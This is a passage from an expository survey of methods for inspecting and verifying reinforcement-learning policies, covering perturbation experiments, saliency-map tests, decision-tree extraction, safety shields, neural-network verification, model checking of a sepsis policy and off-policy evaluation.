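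Recorded episodes can also hide a real cause. In another task, the reward lies behind a door that is sometimes closed, and the policy needs a key to open it. One policy almost always took the key when the door was closed, and took it about half the time when the door was open. It succeeded in 97.4% of episodes when it took the key and 98.9% when it did not. The key looked useless because the door was already open in nearly all the recorded episodes in which the policy did not take it. When Déletang and colleagues prevented the policy from taking the key, its success rate dropped to 49.7%.

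A third experiment tested memory. At the start of a wide corridor, the policy saw a floor tile that indicated which way to turn at the end. A policy with an internal memory and a policy without one both turned correctly in at least 97% of episodes. Halfway along, the researchers pushed each policy to the opposite wall. The policy with memory still turned correctly 99.6% of the time. The policy without memory did so 10.7% of the time after one kind of tile and 0.4% after the other, because it had been walking along the wall on the correct side and using its position as a reminder. A treatment policy without memory could likewise rely on traces of its earlier doses in the patient's chart, and might go wrong if a doctor had given something else.

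An analyst has to suspect that a policy follows a particular cue before designing an experiment to test it. Moving the pill shows that policy A does not follow it, but Déletang and colleagues point out that finding what a policy follows instead can be much harder. In a small maze, it was easy to spot that the cue was the floor. The researchers describe their analysis as labour-intensive, see no clear way to automate it, and did not calculate the uncertainty of their estimates.

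### Testing what a heat map suggests

Suspicions about a policy can come from a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an image that most affect the network's output. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about policies from 11 papers that used such maps. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues tested several of their own claims on A2C policies. In Breakout, the saliency map highlighted the area around a gap in the wall of bricks, which suggested that the policy had learned to aim the ball through gaps. When they shifted the bricks and the gap sideways, the highlighted area did not reliably follow. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the map often highlighted the displayed score, which should not matter to a player. They froze the score, counted it down or replaced it with random numbers. The policy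 earned less reward, usually because it died sooner, and the loss varied with the type of change, but the score's saliency hardly changed. The policy was using the score, but the map did not show how much its play depended on it.

Saliency maps can also create false impressions. Amidar's enemies seemed to the researchers to become more salient as they approached the player, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and saliency. Moving the enemies closer also had almost no effect on their saliency.

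Atrey and colleagues warn against "fat-hand" changes, which alter more than the experimenter intended. Moving the player to another square, for example, also changes its distance from every enemy. But narrow changes can produce unrealistic inputs. If an analyst doubles the heart rate on a patient's chart and leaves every other reading alone, the chart may describe a patient who could not exist, and the analyst may learn little from the policy's response about how it treats real patients.

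### Easier versions of the same game

When a change to the situation makes the task harder, a drop in performance is hard to interpret. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by changing Atari games in ways that made them easier, or at least no harder, for people.

Blüml and colleagues' clearest example is Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stand still whenever the ball was travelling towards the policy. This change should not affect a person who watches the ball, but policies that rely on the opponent's paddle lose points. Saliency maps had not revealed this reliance, since they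 highlight the ball and both paddles.

The researchers compared policies with people on altered versions of 15 games. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a road, and in the altered version the cars do not move. Each of the 128 people practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the altered version for another 15. Compared with the original games, people scored sharply higher on the altered versions of 11 games, noticeably higher on two, and lower on the other two. The most robust of the standard deep-learning policies, trained with a method called IMPALA, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15.

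Those numbers exaggerate the typical gap. Blüml and colleagues chose alterations that had already lowered most policies' scores and that they expected people to handle well. People also played the altered version last, when they had the most practice. Still, practice alone is unlikely to explain why people improved where the policies did much worse.

To check whether the policies failed simply because the screen looked unfamiliar, the researchers also tested policies that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels. Colour changes barely affected these policies, but most gameplay changes still lowered their scores considerably. So unfamiliar pixels explain only some of the failures.

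### CyberStrike: one false reading at a time

Bissey and colleagues at MITRE tested every input of a policy. In their game, CyberStrike, the policy controls four Blue hackers whose goal is to break into a target machine in a Red network of eight. Some Red machines defend others. A hacker who attacks a defended machine provokes a counterattack and is lost for the rest of the episode. These defences are hidden from the policy at first, but one of the hackers can eavesdrop on a machine and learn its defenders without risk. The best strategy is to eavesdrop, break into undefended machines and work inwards to the target.

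The policy observes 100 numbers. Three describe each of the four hackers and eight Red machines, and the other 64 record the available information on whether each Red machine defends each of the others. At every step, the policy assigns each hacker a Red machine or nothing, so there are 9⁴ = 6,561 possible combinations.

Bissey and colleagues trained policies with DQN and A2C until they won 90% of games at the last training level. They then froze the policies and recorded 10,000 steps, including the activations and the game state. They made 5% of the actions random, so the record also covers some situations the policies would not have reached on their own.

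At each recorded step, the researchers changed one of the 100 numbers in the policy's observation while the game continued from the true state. The altered observation had to be possible in the game, and the change had to resemble a plausible sensor fault. Because an algorithm picked changes that would push the policy towards a particular action, the results show how badly one misleading value can affect the policy. An ordinary sensor fault would usually have a smaller effect.

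If the policy's action stayed the same, the test ended there. If it changed, the researchers ran the episode to the end with no further alterations and measured several outcomes, which they call properties: whether Blue won, how many Red machines and Blue hackers were left, and how long the game lasted. The impact of a change on a property P is

impact = P(altered run) − P(unaltered run)

In a random game, the analyst can repeat both runs and average the difference over all pairs. For example, if unaltered runs from some moment leave 2, 3 and 4 Red machines and altered runs leave 4, 5 and 6, the average impact is 2.

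A simpler measure in the framework scores 1 if the two outcomes differ and 0 if they match. If the game involves chance, this measure needs a baseline. For example, if Blue wins half the time with or without the false reading, half of all pairs will differ even though the false reading had no effect. An analyst can get the baseline by comparing unaltered runs with each other.

### The most influential inputs and moments

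Bissey and colleagues ranked a DQN policy's inputs by how much altering each one increased the number of Red machines left at the end. The most influential input recorded whether machine 3 defends machine 2. In their example network, machine 3 defends machine 2, which defends the target. If the input does not show that machine 2 is defended, the policy may attack it directly and lose a hacker.

Eight of the ten most influential inputs described the structure of the network. Bissey and colleagues conclude that an attacker's best chance is to distort the policy's information about that structure. However, 64 of the 100 inputs describe structure, so ten inputs drawn at random would include 6.4 of them on average, and eight or more about 23% of the time. The count of eight is therefore weak evidence that structural inputs are especially influential. The top-ranked input is more useful, because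 the rules of the game explain why a mistake there would be harmful.

The ranking also averages only over input changes that altered the action. Suppose altering input X changes the action in 1% of tests and then leaves three extra Red machines, while altering input Y changes it in 50% of tests and leaves one extra. X ranks above Y, even though X leaves an average of 0.03 extra machines over all tests and Y leaves 0.5. An operator deciding which sensor to protect would want to know both how often a false reading changes the action and how much damage results when it does.

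Altering the top-ranked input at steps 10 and 15 produced the largest increases in surviving Red machines, while altering it in the first two steps reduced the number that survived, which helped Blue. This reduction could be chance. If not, some of the policy's normal opening moves are worse at clearing Red machines than the moves it makes when misled. Those opening moves may still be sensible, because the game also penalizes using and losing hackers, and the policy may be saving them. Comparing the returns of the altered and unaltered runs would show whether the opening is a mistake. Perturbation experiments can therefore reveal weaknesses in a policy's ordinary play as well as in its response to bad data.

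Bissey and colleagues also describe changes that should have no effect. Once Blue has broken into a machine, it no longer matters whether that machine defends another, so an expert or an ideal policy would ignore a false reading about it. The researchers do not report how often their policies passed this check, but it is one of the easiest to adapt to other systems because the analyst only needs to know what is irrelevant, not which action is best. For example, a sepsis policy should recommend the same dose if someone changes the patient's bed number.

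### Sparse areas of the activation map

Bissey and colleagues plotted the policy's activations on a t-SNE map and coloured each point by the impact of perturbations there. In a dense area, perturbations rarely changed the number of surviving Red machines. In sparser areas, they increased it more often. The researchers suggest that the policy is more vulnerable in the sparse areas because it had less training there.

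They did not test this explanation, and the map is poor evidence for it. t-SNE does not preserve density reliably, as the section on activations described. The points also come from episodes recorded after training, so they show which states the frozen policy visits, not which states it visited during training. Position on the map also depends on the stage of the game, and a wrong move may do more damage at some stages than at others. A training log would show how often the policy had visited similar states. A stronger test would be to continue training the policy from those states and check whether the same perturbations then do less damage.

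### Perturbations designed for another policy

An analyst may not have the weights of the policy under inspection, and an attacker usually will not. Either might design perturbations on a substitute policy and hope that they also work on the real one. Bissey and colleagues tested whether perturbations transfer this way between five CyberStrike policies, three trained with A2C and two with DQN. The policies also differed in how much the chance of a successful hack varied during training, and one DQN policy trained only in a version of CyberStrike where hacks always worked.

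The researchers designed perturbations on each of the five policies and applied them to all five. They tried to make the policy either do nothing or take the action that the source policy had used most often in lost games relative to won ones. They recorded whether a perturbation changed the action at all, whether it produced exactly the intended action, and how many of the four hackers received the intended orders.

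A perturbation's success depended mainly on which policy received it. Each A2C policy changed its action at about the same rate regardless of which policy the perturbation was designed on or which action it was meant to produce. Perturbations rarely made an A2C policy take the exact intended action, and those designed on that policy did so about as often as those designed on another.

The DQN policies behaved differently. Perturbations designed on the policy itself produced the intended action 45.8% of the time for one DQN policy and 2.3% for the other. Perturbations designed on other policies never did. An analyst who tested the more vulnerable policy only with perturbations from other policies would have wrongly concluded that nobody could steer it towards a chosen action.

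Bissey and colleagues suggest that A2C policies may be more vulnerable to transferred attacks than DQN policies, at least in this setting. Five policies are too few to attribute the difference to the algorithm, especially when the two DQN policies differ by a factor of 20. If perturbations designed for other policies work as well on the A2C policies as perturbations designed for them, the A2C policies may simply change their action after almost any disturbance. Applying random perturbations of the same size would test this.

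A policy retrained to resist perturbations still needs to be tested again. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that policies trained for robustness in Atari games were sensitive to different changes than ordinary policies were, and that their sensitivity fluctuated much more over time. An analyst who repeats only the perturbations that made the original policy fail could miss new weaknesses.

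CyberStrike is a small game that the researchers built, and the configuration they published has one fixed network layout. With a different layout, other links would probably rank highest. The researchers also altered only one input at one step in each run. A broken sensor can give wrong readings for hours, and a policy that receives the same information from two sources may be unaffected by an error in one but not by errors in both. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs to test at every step, and sequences of changes over several steps add many more combinations.

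### Varying many settings at once in Atlatl

When an analyst can't test every combination of settings, they can vary many settings together and use statistics to separate their effects. *Adversarial Experimentation in Atlatl* (2025), a thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, takes this approach to military decision aids. Atlatl is a wargame played on a hexagonal grid. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) describes the game's combat model as deliberately simplistic, which makes it fast enough for large experiments. Designers can choose how to score the game, and in *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) the score depends mainly on combat results and control of cities.

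The thesis changes the scenario, including the terrain, instead of the policy's observation. It tests two scripted programs with human-written rules and a neural network called Pascal that had trained on the test scenario. The 20,000 scenarios came from Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each setting's range into 20,000 slices and uses each slice once, so the scenarios cover every range evenly.

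Some scenarios favour one side regardless of who is playing. The thesis therefore takes Blue's score against Red in each scenario and subtracts the score Red's own program gets when it plays Blue's side against itself. If Blue scores 100 where Red's program would have scored 140, the difference is −40, a poor result that would not be apparent from the raw score.

The thesis then uses Sobol indices to find the influential settings. The basic index for a setting Xᵢ is the share of the variation in the outcome Y that the setting explains by itself:

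Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Suppose a policy loses 100 points only when a battle is long and the terrain is unfamiliar, and each condition holds independently in half of all scenarios. The average loss is 50 points in long battles and 0 in short ones, so the variance of these averages is 625, compared with a total variance of 1,875. Battle length and terrain therefore each have an index of one third, and the remaining third comes from their combination. An analyst who started with a short battle on familiar terrain and changed one setting at a time, as in CyberStrike, would find no loss.

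The scripted programs did worst when the forces were unequal or the opponent changed. The neural network was more sensitive to the length of the scenario and to groups of terrain features that were new to it. Terrain changes near the centre of the map had especially consistent effects. A second stage searched for small changes to a scenario that would lower performance further, and found changes that lowered it by up to 65%. It found larger reductions than differential evolution, a standard optimisation method, and did so more efficiently.

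The 65% drop comes from a deliberate search, so it is a worst case rather than a typical one. Results from one network on one small scenario also cannot show how neural networks in general compare with scripts. A network trained on a single scenario could be expected to struggle with new terrain.

Changing the terrain also doesn't show why the network fails. It may misread an unfamiliar map, or it may read the map correctly and choose bad tactics for it. Subtracting the score of the Red-against-Red match corrects for how hard the scenario is, but doesn't distinguish between these two faults. An experimenter could separate them by leaving the real terrain as it was in training and altering only the map the network receives. If the network then plays as badly as it does on the new terrain, the unfamiliar input alone can cause the failure.

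## Simplified copies of the policy and formal proofs

An experiment tests a suspicion that the analyst already has. Analysts can look for rules that nobody suspected by copying the policy into a form that people can read. They can also try to prove that the policy meets a requirement in every situation of a given kind, which would rule out failures that nobody thought to test for. Analysts often combine the two approaches because it is easier to prove things about a simple copy than about a large network.

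### Copying a policy into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the observation, such as "is the patient's blood pressure below 65?" Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which names an action. An algorithm can fit a tree to examples of what the policy does. If those examples come only from the policy's own recorded episodes, one small mistake can take the tree to a state that the policy never visited. The tree has no examples for that state, so it is likely to make another mistake there, and the errors build up.

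An older method called DAgger deals with this by letting the tree act and collecting new examples wherever it ends up. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, refined it into a method called VIPER:

1. Run the latest tree for several episodes and record the states it reaches. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network acts.
2. Query the network for its action in each of these states, and add the pairs to a growing dataset.
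3. Draw a training set from the dataset, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a new tree to the training set and go back to step 1.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best. The weight of a state s is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a)

where V and Q are the network's values. Like the importance score in the HIGHLIGHTS summaries, the weight is high where the choice of action matters most.

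Bastani and colleagues use an example to show why matching as many actions as possible is a poor goal. The network moves left along a corridor and, one square before the end, steps down to collect a reward of 30. The right-hand end has a reward of slightly less than 30. If each end is ten moves away, a copy that always goes left matches the network on nine of its ten moves but earns nothing, because it never steps down. A copy that always goes right earns almost as much as the network, even though it matches only one move in ten.

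The weights also keep the trees small. In Atari Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to get a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. Still, *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. Harder tasks need much larger trees. For a simulated running robot, VIPER produced a tree of 9,757 nodes that still earned slightly less reward than the network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can always look up which rules in such a tree led to a given action, but cannot work through the whole tree.

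The weights can lead to a tree that leaves out the network's errors. For a network that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, V(s) equals max Q(s,a), so the weight and the HIGHLIGHTS score are identical. Sepsis patients A, B and C in the HIGHLIGHTS example would have weights of 20, 1 and 60. If each appeared once in the dataset, only 1 training example in 81 would be patient B, for whom the network mistakenly recommends a harmful high dose. A small tree could easily give B the same low dose as A and C. The tree would then be safer than the network, and an analyst reading it would miss the network's most dangerous error.

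A policy trained with PPO has no Q-values, so VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. The weight then measures how improbable the network's least likely action is, not how much harm that action would do.

### Policy graphs

A policy graph shows both the actions a policy takes and what tends to happen next, while a tree shows only the actions. To build the graph, the analyst chooses readable statements, called predicates, such as "the pole is falling to the left", and groups all states where the same predicates are true into one node. Running the policy then shows how often it takes each action at each node and which node follows. ARLIN's graphs are similar, except that a clustering algorithm forms the nodes.

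Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs in the Context of Reinforcement Learning*, built graphs of DQN policies that balance a pole on a cart, using 2,000 runs for each policy. A program can use such a graph to answer three questions:

- What will the policy do in this state? The answer is its most frequent action at that node.
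- When does it take this action? The program lists the nodes where the action is most likely.
- Why did it not take the other action here? The program finds a similar node where the policy usually does take it, and reports which predicates differ.

The answer to the last question is a difference between two nodes, which may or may not be the cause of the policy's choice.

Such answers can sound sensible without being true of the policy, so Climent and colleagues tested the graph by letting it control the cart. At each step it took the most frequent action at the current node. With the original ten predicates, it often dropped the pole or ran the cart off the track. The researchers concluded that the predicates could not describe a pole that leans to one side but stays steady because the cart is moving. After they added two predicates for this case, the graph succeeded in 78.2% of runs, compared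 with 78.7% for the networks.

They also let the graph and the network take turns at random. This mixture succeeded in 73.0% of runs, compared with 5.5% for a mixture of the network and random actions, so the graph's choices are largely compatible with the network's. But the two can have similar success rates and still fail in different situations, and the graph failed more often between about steps 25 and 50.

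### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is how often a copy takes the same action as the policy, over a stated set of states. The choice of states matters a great deal. Suppose an analyst compares a sepsis policy with its tree in 10,000 visited states, and they agree in 9,800. The fidelity is 98%. Now suppose that 250 of the states, or 2.5%, are emergencies, and that all 200 disagreements occur there. The tree agrees with the policy in only 50 of the 250 emergencies:

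| States | Number | Agreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,750 | 9,750 | 100% |
| Emergency | 250 | 50 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,800 | 98% |

The tree is an excellent guide to the policy's routine decisions but very misleading about its emergency decisions. An analyst should therefore report fidelity separately for the states where mistakes are dangerous, and say whether those states came from running the policy or the copy.

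In practice, too, a policy can have high overall agreement and still fail a safety requirement. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had large language models write the weights of small policy networks and then correct them against a list of optimal actions. In one run, a correction raised agreement with the list to 98.4%, but the network no longer met a safety requirement about fuel reserves that it had met before. A further correction, based on a formal check of the policy, fixed this.

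### Trees that describe mistakes

An analyst can study one kind of mistake without copying the whole policy. In *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Carmel and Katz (2023) label pairs of states and actions as desirable or undesirable and fit a decision tree that separates them. The tree describes when the policy behaves badly, and developers can use it to retrain the policy. Whenever the tree flags an action during training, the program reduces a positive reward or makes a negative one more negative.

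Carmel and Katz tried this on three policies. The first, Aurora, controls how fast a computer sends data over a network, the second runs the traffic lights at a junction, and the third plays Snake, a game in which a growing snake has to reach apples.

| Policy | Unwanted behaviour | Labelled pairs (bad, good) | Depth of tree | Reduction after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Slowing down when the network is clear | 11,000, 11,000 | 9 | About 60% |
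| Traffic lights | Giving a green light to empty lanes while others are jammed | 14,000, 82,000 | 10 | 89.4% |
| Snake | Turning away from the apple with no obstacle nearby | 3,500, 18,000 | 8 | 93% |

All three trees classified the pairs with at least 99% accuracy. Retraining did not reduce the reward for Aurora or the traffic lights, but reduced it by about 1.5% in Snake. However, the retrained policy is a new policy and needs its own inspection.

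The readability of these trees depends on the features the analyst supplies. Carmel and Katz built the traffic tree from features such as the average number of occupied segments near the junction. When they replaced these with the features designed for Snake, the tree's depth grew from 10 to 20 and it became harder to interpret.

The method is less well tested as a way to discover the cause of a mistake. For Aurora, the researchers looked for bad decisions in periods when ten recent readings of the ratio of packets sent to packets received were all below 1.2. The tree then learned thresholds of 1.195 and 1.2, which they interpret as the boundary between good and bad network conditions, but they had used this same boundary to choose the examples. The experiment shows that a tree can recover a rule behind a set of labels. A harder test would use labels from experts who recognise bad decisions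 but cannot state a rule, which is the situation the method is meant for.

### Explaining a safety shield

Some systems restrict a policy with a shield, a program that blocks actions it calculates to be too risky. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use trees to explain the shield instead of the policy. They start from a model of the environment and a safety rule. The risk of an action is the probability of breaking the rule within a set number of steps if the system takes that action now and the safest available actions afterwards. A user-chosen limit on this risk divides states into four classes:

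- **Safe:** every action is within the limit.
- **Critical:** some actions are within the limit and others are not.
- **Dangerous:** every action exceeds the limit, so the shield allows only the least risky.
- **Unsafe:** the system has already broken the rule.

The explanation comes in up to three stages. Suppose a car is 4 metres from an obstacle and the driver asks why it cannot keep its speed. One tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. Another, which covers only critical states, shows that the car has to brake because the distance is less than 5 metres. If the driver wants more detail, the program displays the likely course of events, in which braking after one more step at this speed would not prevent a collision.

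Splitting the explanation usually makes each tree smaller. The table gives the sizes for a highway simulation.

| Scenario | Shield's lookup table | Single tree | Tree that classifies states | Tree that explains actions (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
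| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

On a laptop, computing a highway shield took at most 50 seconds and fitting a tree took at most 17.4 seconds. Unlike VIPER's trees, these are exact copies, matching the shield in every state of the model. But they only show which actions the policy may take, not which of them it will choose. Rieder and colleagues measure clarity by the number of nodes and have not yet tested the explanations on users.

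The limit also applies to one action at a time, so risks can accumulate. Suppose a policy makes ten moves that each carry a 5% risk of an accident, when a safe alternative is available each time. A shield with a limit of 7.5%, which Rieder and colleagues used in one task, would allow all ten. The chance of an accident would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This problem disappears if the limit is zero, as in the highway simulation.

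### Proofs about a region of inputs

Testing a policy on a million inputs doesn't show what it does on the inputs in between. Neural-network verification checks whether a property holds for every input in a region, for example that a policy never recommends more than a certain dose when blood pressure is between 90 and 110 and every other reading is within a stated range.

For example, a tiny network might have one input, x, between 0 and 1, and output relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5), where relu replaces negative numbers with 0. The requirement is that the output never exceeds 0.8. The first term is between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the output is between −0.5 and 1. This range is too wide to prove the requirement, because the calculation ignores that both terms depend on the same x. The program therefore splits the range of x into quarters and repeats the calculation for each.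 The upper limits are now 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75. All are below 0.8, which proves the requirement for every possible x.

If the requirement were false, further splitting would usually help the program find an input that breaks it. The leading tools use tighter limits than this, but also alternate between calculating limits and splitting. However, the number of pieces can grow very quickly.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report progress in checking ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advises aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Early attempts to check its 186 queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved the property in 139 queries and found an input that violates it in the other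 47.

| Networks | Weights | Inputs that vary | Queries | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Safety checks for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100% |
| Generators of road images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| Small image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 180 | 84% |
| Larger image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |

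The sets differ in difficulty, and the CIFAR-100 set excludes the easiest queries. Still, the results for the image generators suggest that a large network can be practical to verify if only a few of its inputs vary. This is encouraging for policies that observe a few dozen numbers, but less so for policies that use camera images.

These results also weaken one of the original reasons for copying a policy into a tree, which was that trees were faster to verify. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far a Pong observation could change before the action changed. The calculation took under 3 seconds per state for a tree. For a network trained on the same seven inputs, the leading tool of the time took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states and did not finish within an hour on a fifth.

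Verification tools can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition at least once gave an incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did this once and the worst tool 955 times, largely because of a last-minute bug. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, had no such errors. An analyst can check a claimed violation by running the network on the input, but there is no equally simple check for a claimed proof. Running a second, independent tool helps, and the organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that another program can check.

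### Proofs about a whole episode

A policy that makes a reasonable choice at every step can still fail over time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose actions are robust to small disturbances at each step, but whose small errors compound until it breaks a safety rule. Proving a property of a whole episode requires a model of how the environment responds to the policy's actions.

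If the model involves no chance, a program can sometimes write out every step as one large formula. Bastani and colleagues did this for a simplified Pong, in which the player must keep a bouncing ball from hitting the floor. Their copy, a tree with 31 nodes, had played perfectly in tests. When they tried to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, the solver found a counterexample. If the ball starts near the edge, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. They added one rule to the tree to correct a poor action, ran the solver again, and proved in under 5 seconds that the new tree never loses.

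When outcomes depend on chance, the usual tool is probabilistic model checking. It treats the environment as a Markov decision process, with several possible actions in each state. Fixing the policy leaves one action per state, which turns the process into a Markov chain with one set of probabilities for what happens next in each state. The model checker can then calculate the probability of ever reaching a failure.

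Consider a policy that runs a machine. From the normal state, the machine finishes its job with probability 0.9 and becomes degraded with probability 0.1. From the degraded state, it returns to normal with probability 0.8 and fails with probability 0.2. Let N be the probability of eventually failing from normal, and D the probability from degraded. Then

N = 0.1 × D

D = 0.2 + 0.8 × N

Substituting the second equation into the first gives N = 0.02 + 0.08N, so N = 0.02/0.92, or about 0.022. The direct route to failure accounts for 0.02, and the rest comes from machines that recover and become degraded again. If the requirement is a failure probability of at most 0.02, the policy narrowly violates it. A thousand simulated episodes would contain 22 failures, give or take 5, so they could not reliably distinguish this policy from one that meets the requirement.

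Requirements can also specify an order of events. An analyst might write

P≥0.99(¬collision U goal)

which means that, with probability at least 0.99, the system avoids collisions until it reaches the goal.

Real models have too many states to solve by hand. A program called COOL-MC builds the chain by starting from the initial state, querying the policy for its action, adding every state that could follow, and repeating this for each new state. The chain therefore includes only states that the policy can reach. COOL-MC then passes the chain to a model checker called Storm. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes Storm in detail.

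### A sepsis policy under model checking

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied this method to a simulated version of the sepsis problem. The model is built from the records of about 17,000 patients. It groups their conditions into 716 clusters and adds a starting state that assigns patients to clusters at the frequencies seen at admission. The 25 actions combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor.

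Before looking at any policy, Gross calculated the limits of what treatment can achieve in this model. The best possible policy has a survival probability of 0.8751, and the worst has 0.633. Whatever the treatment, at least 5% of patients die without entering a state of severe organ failure. Simulation alone could not establish these limits, because nobody can simulate every policy.

Gross then trained a neural network with PPO, starting from a copy of the best possible policy, and built the trained policy's Markov chain. The chain had 717 states and 35,045 transitions, compared with 112,821 transitions in the full model. Patients' probability of survival was also 0.8751, which is unsurprising given the policy's training, and their probability of death was 0.1249. Under this policy, about 22% of patients survive without receiving any treatment, over half receive the maximum dose of fluid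 at some stage, and about 10% receive the maximum of both treatments.

The policy's result was optimal, but the policy may still have a weakness. The network receives 47 readings for each cluster, and Gross shuffled them one at a time to see which affected its choices most. In 93.4% of states, the most influential reading was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. Gross suggests that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. But the network only ever received 716 different sets of readings, so it may instead have used the previous dose to tell clusters apart. An analyst could test these explanations by gradually raising the previous dose, with the other readings fixed, and checking whether the recommendation changes with it. Under either explanation, an unusual previous dose could lead the policy to a poor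 recommendation.

The method can also be used outside medicine. *COOL-MC* (2026) applies it to a policy that manages a stock of blood platelets, and a second paper with the same short title, *COOL-MC* (2026), applies it to bridge maintenance.

### What a proof assumes

The probability of 0.1249 is exact for the model, which is itself an estimate. Its transition probabilities come from patients treated between 2001 and 2012, and its clusters ignore differences between the patients within them. Gross warns that nobody should use it to guide medical practice. The proof also covers only the 716 sets of readings at the cluster centres, and a real patient's readings will fall between them. The network, with 47 inputs and roughly 800,000 weights, is small enough to make a neural-network verifier worth trying on the regions around those centres.

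Analysts can check how much uncertainty in the model affects the result by replacing single probabilities with ranges, which Storm supports. If the machine's chance of failing from the degraded state is between 0.1 and 0.3 instead of exactly 0.2, the overall failure probability is between 1.1% and 3.2%.

For a decision-support system, the model also has to include the operator. Suppose the policy only gives advice, and the operator follows it half the time in the degraded state. If the operator's own habit fails with probability 0.4 in that state, the combined failure probability there is 0.3. The overall failure probability is then 3.2%, compared with 2.2% in the proof for the policy alone.

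A proof can also be correct for a property that omits an important requirement. A robot that never moves satisfies the requirement that the probability of a collision be at most 0.01. Requiring it to reach the goal as well rules this out, but still permits a route that damages the floor. Bastani and colleagues proved that a tree keeps a pole upright, but only for the first ten steps and under simplified physics. On another pole-balancing task, both their network and its tree earned a perfect reward, but neither was stable in the engineering sense of settling at the balance point.

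Finally, the proof has to apply to the system that people will use. COOL-MC, for example, replaces an unavailable action with the first available one in alphabetical order. If the deployed software handles unavailable actions differently, the proof applies to a different policy. COOL-MC also supports only policies without memory, so an analyst cannot use it directly to check a network that carries information from one step to the next.

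The gap is widest when the proof is about a simplified copy of the policy. The losing start that the solver found for the Pong tree was not a problem for the original network, but Bastani and colleagues note that the network could have other failures that they had no way to find. Correcting the tree did not remove any such failures from the network.

Fidelity must be extremely high to close this gap. A copy and a policy without memory behave identically until they first disagree. If they disagree in a fraction d of the states that the copy visits, and an episode lasts T steps, the chance of at least one disagreement in an episode is at most T × d. With 98% fidelity and 20 steps, this bound is 40%. A proof that the copy fails in at most 1% of episodes would therefore guarantee only that the policy fails in at most 41%. Reducing the gap to one percentage point would require 99.95% fidelity.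 If the tree performs well enough, it is simpler to use it in place of the network, as Bastani and colleagues intended.

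## Evidence from records of past human decisions

Researchers in medicine rarely have a better simulator than Gross's sepsis model, which was built from old patient records, and trying an unproven policy on patients would be unethical. Analysts therefore use the records to estimate how patients would have fared if the policy had chosen their treatment. Estimating a policy's performance from decisions that someone else made is called off-policy evaluation.

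A record shows only what happened after the doctor's own choice. Where the policy would have chosen differently, nobody knows the outcome.

### Reweighting patients

Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling to correct for test configurations that their search had picked too often. The same idea works for patients. Call the clinicians' habits π_b and the policy under evaluation π_e, and let H be one patient's whole history of states and actions. The probability of H is the chance of the starting state, times the probability of each action, times the probability of each change in the patient's condition. A patient's body responds to a dose in the same way whoever chose it, so only the action probabilities differ between π_b and π_e. Everything else cancels when the analyst divides one probability by the other:

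w(H) = P_e(H) / P_b(H) = [π_e(a₀|s₀) / π_b(a₀|s₀)] × [π_e(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × …

The analyst multiplies each patient's return R by this weight and averages over all N patients:

estimated value = (1/N) × Σ w(H) × R(H)

The average is right because each history appears in the records with probability P_b(H), and P_b(H) × w(H) is P_e(H), the probability of the same history under the new policy.

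This method doesn't require a model of the disease, but clinicians must sometimes have taken every action that the policy would take, and the recorded state must include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. The analyst also has to estimate π_b, the probability with which a doctor chose a dose, because charts don't include it.

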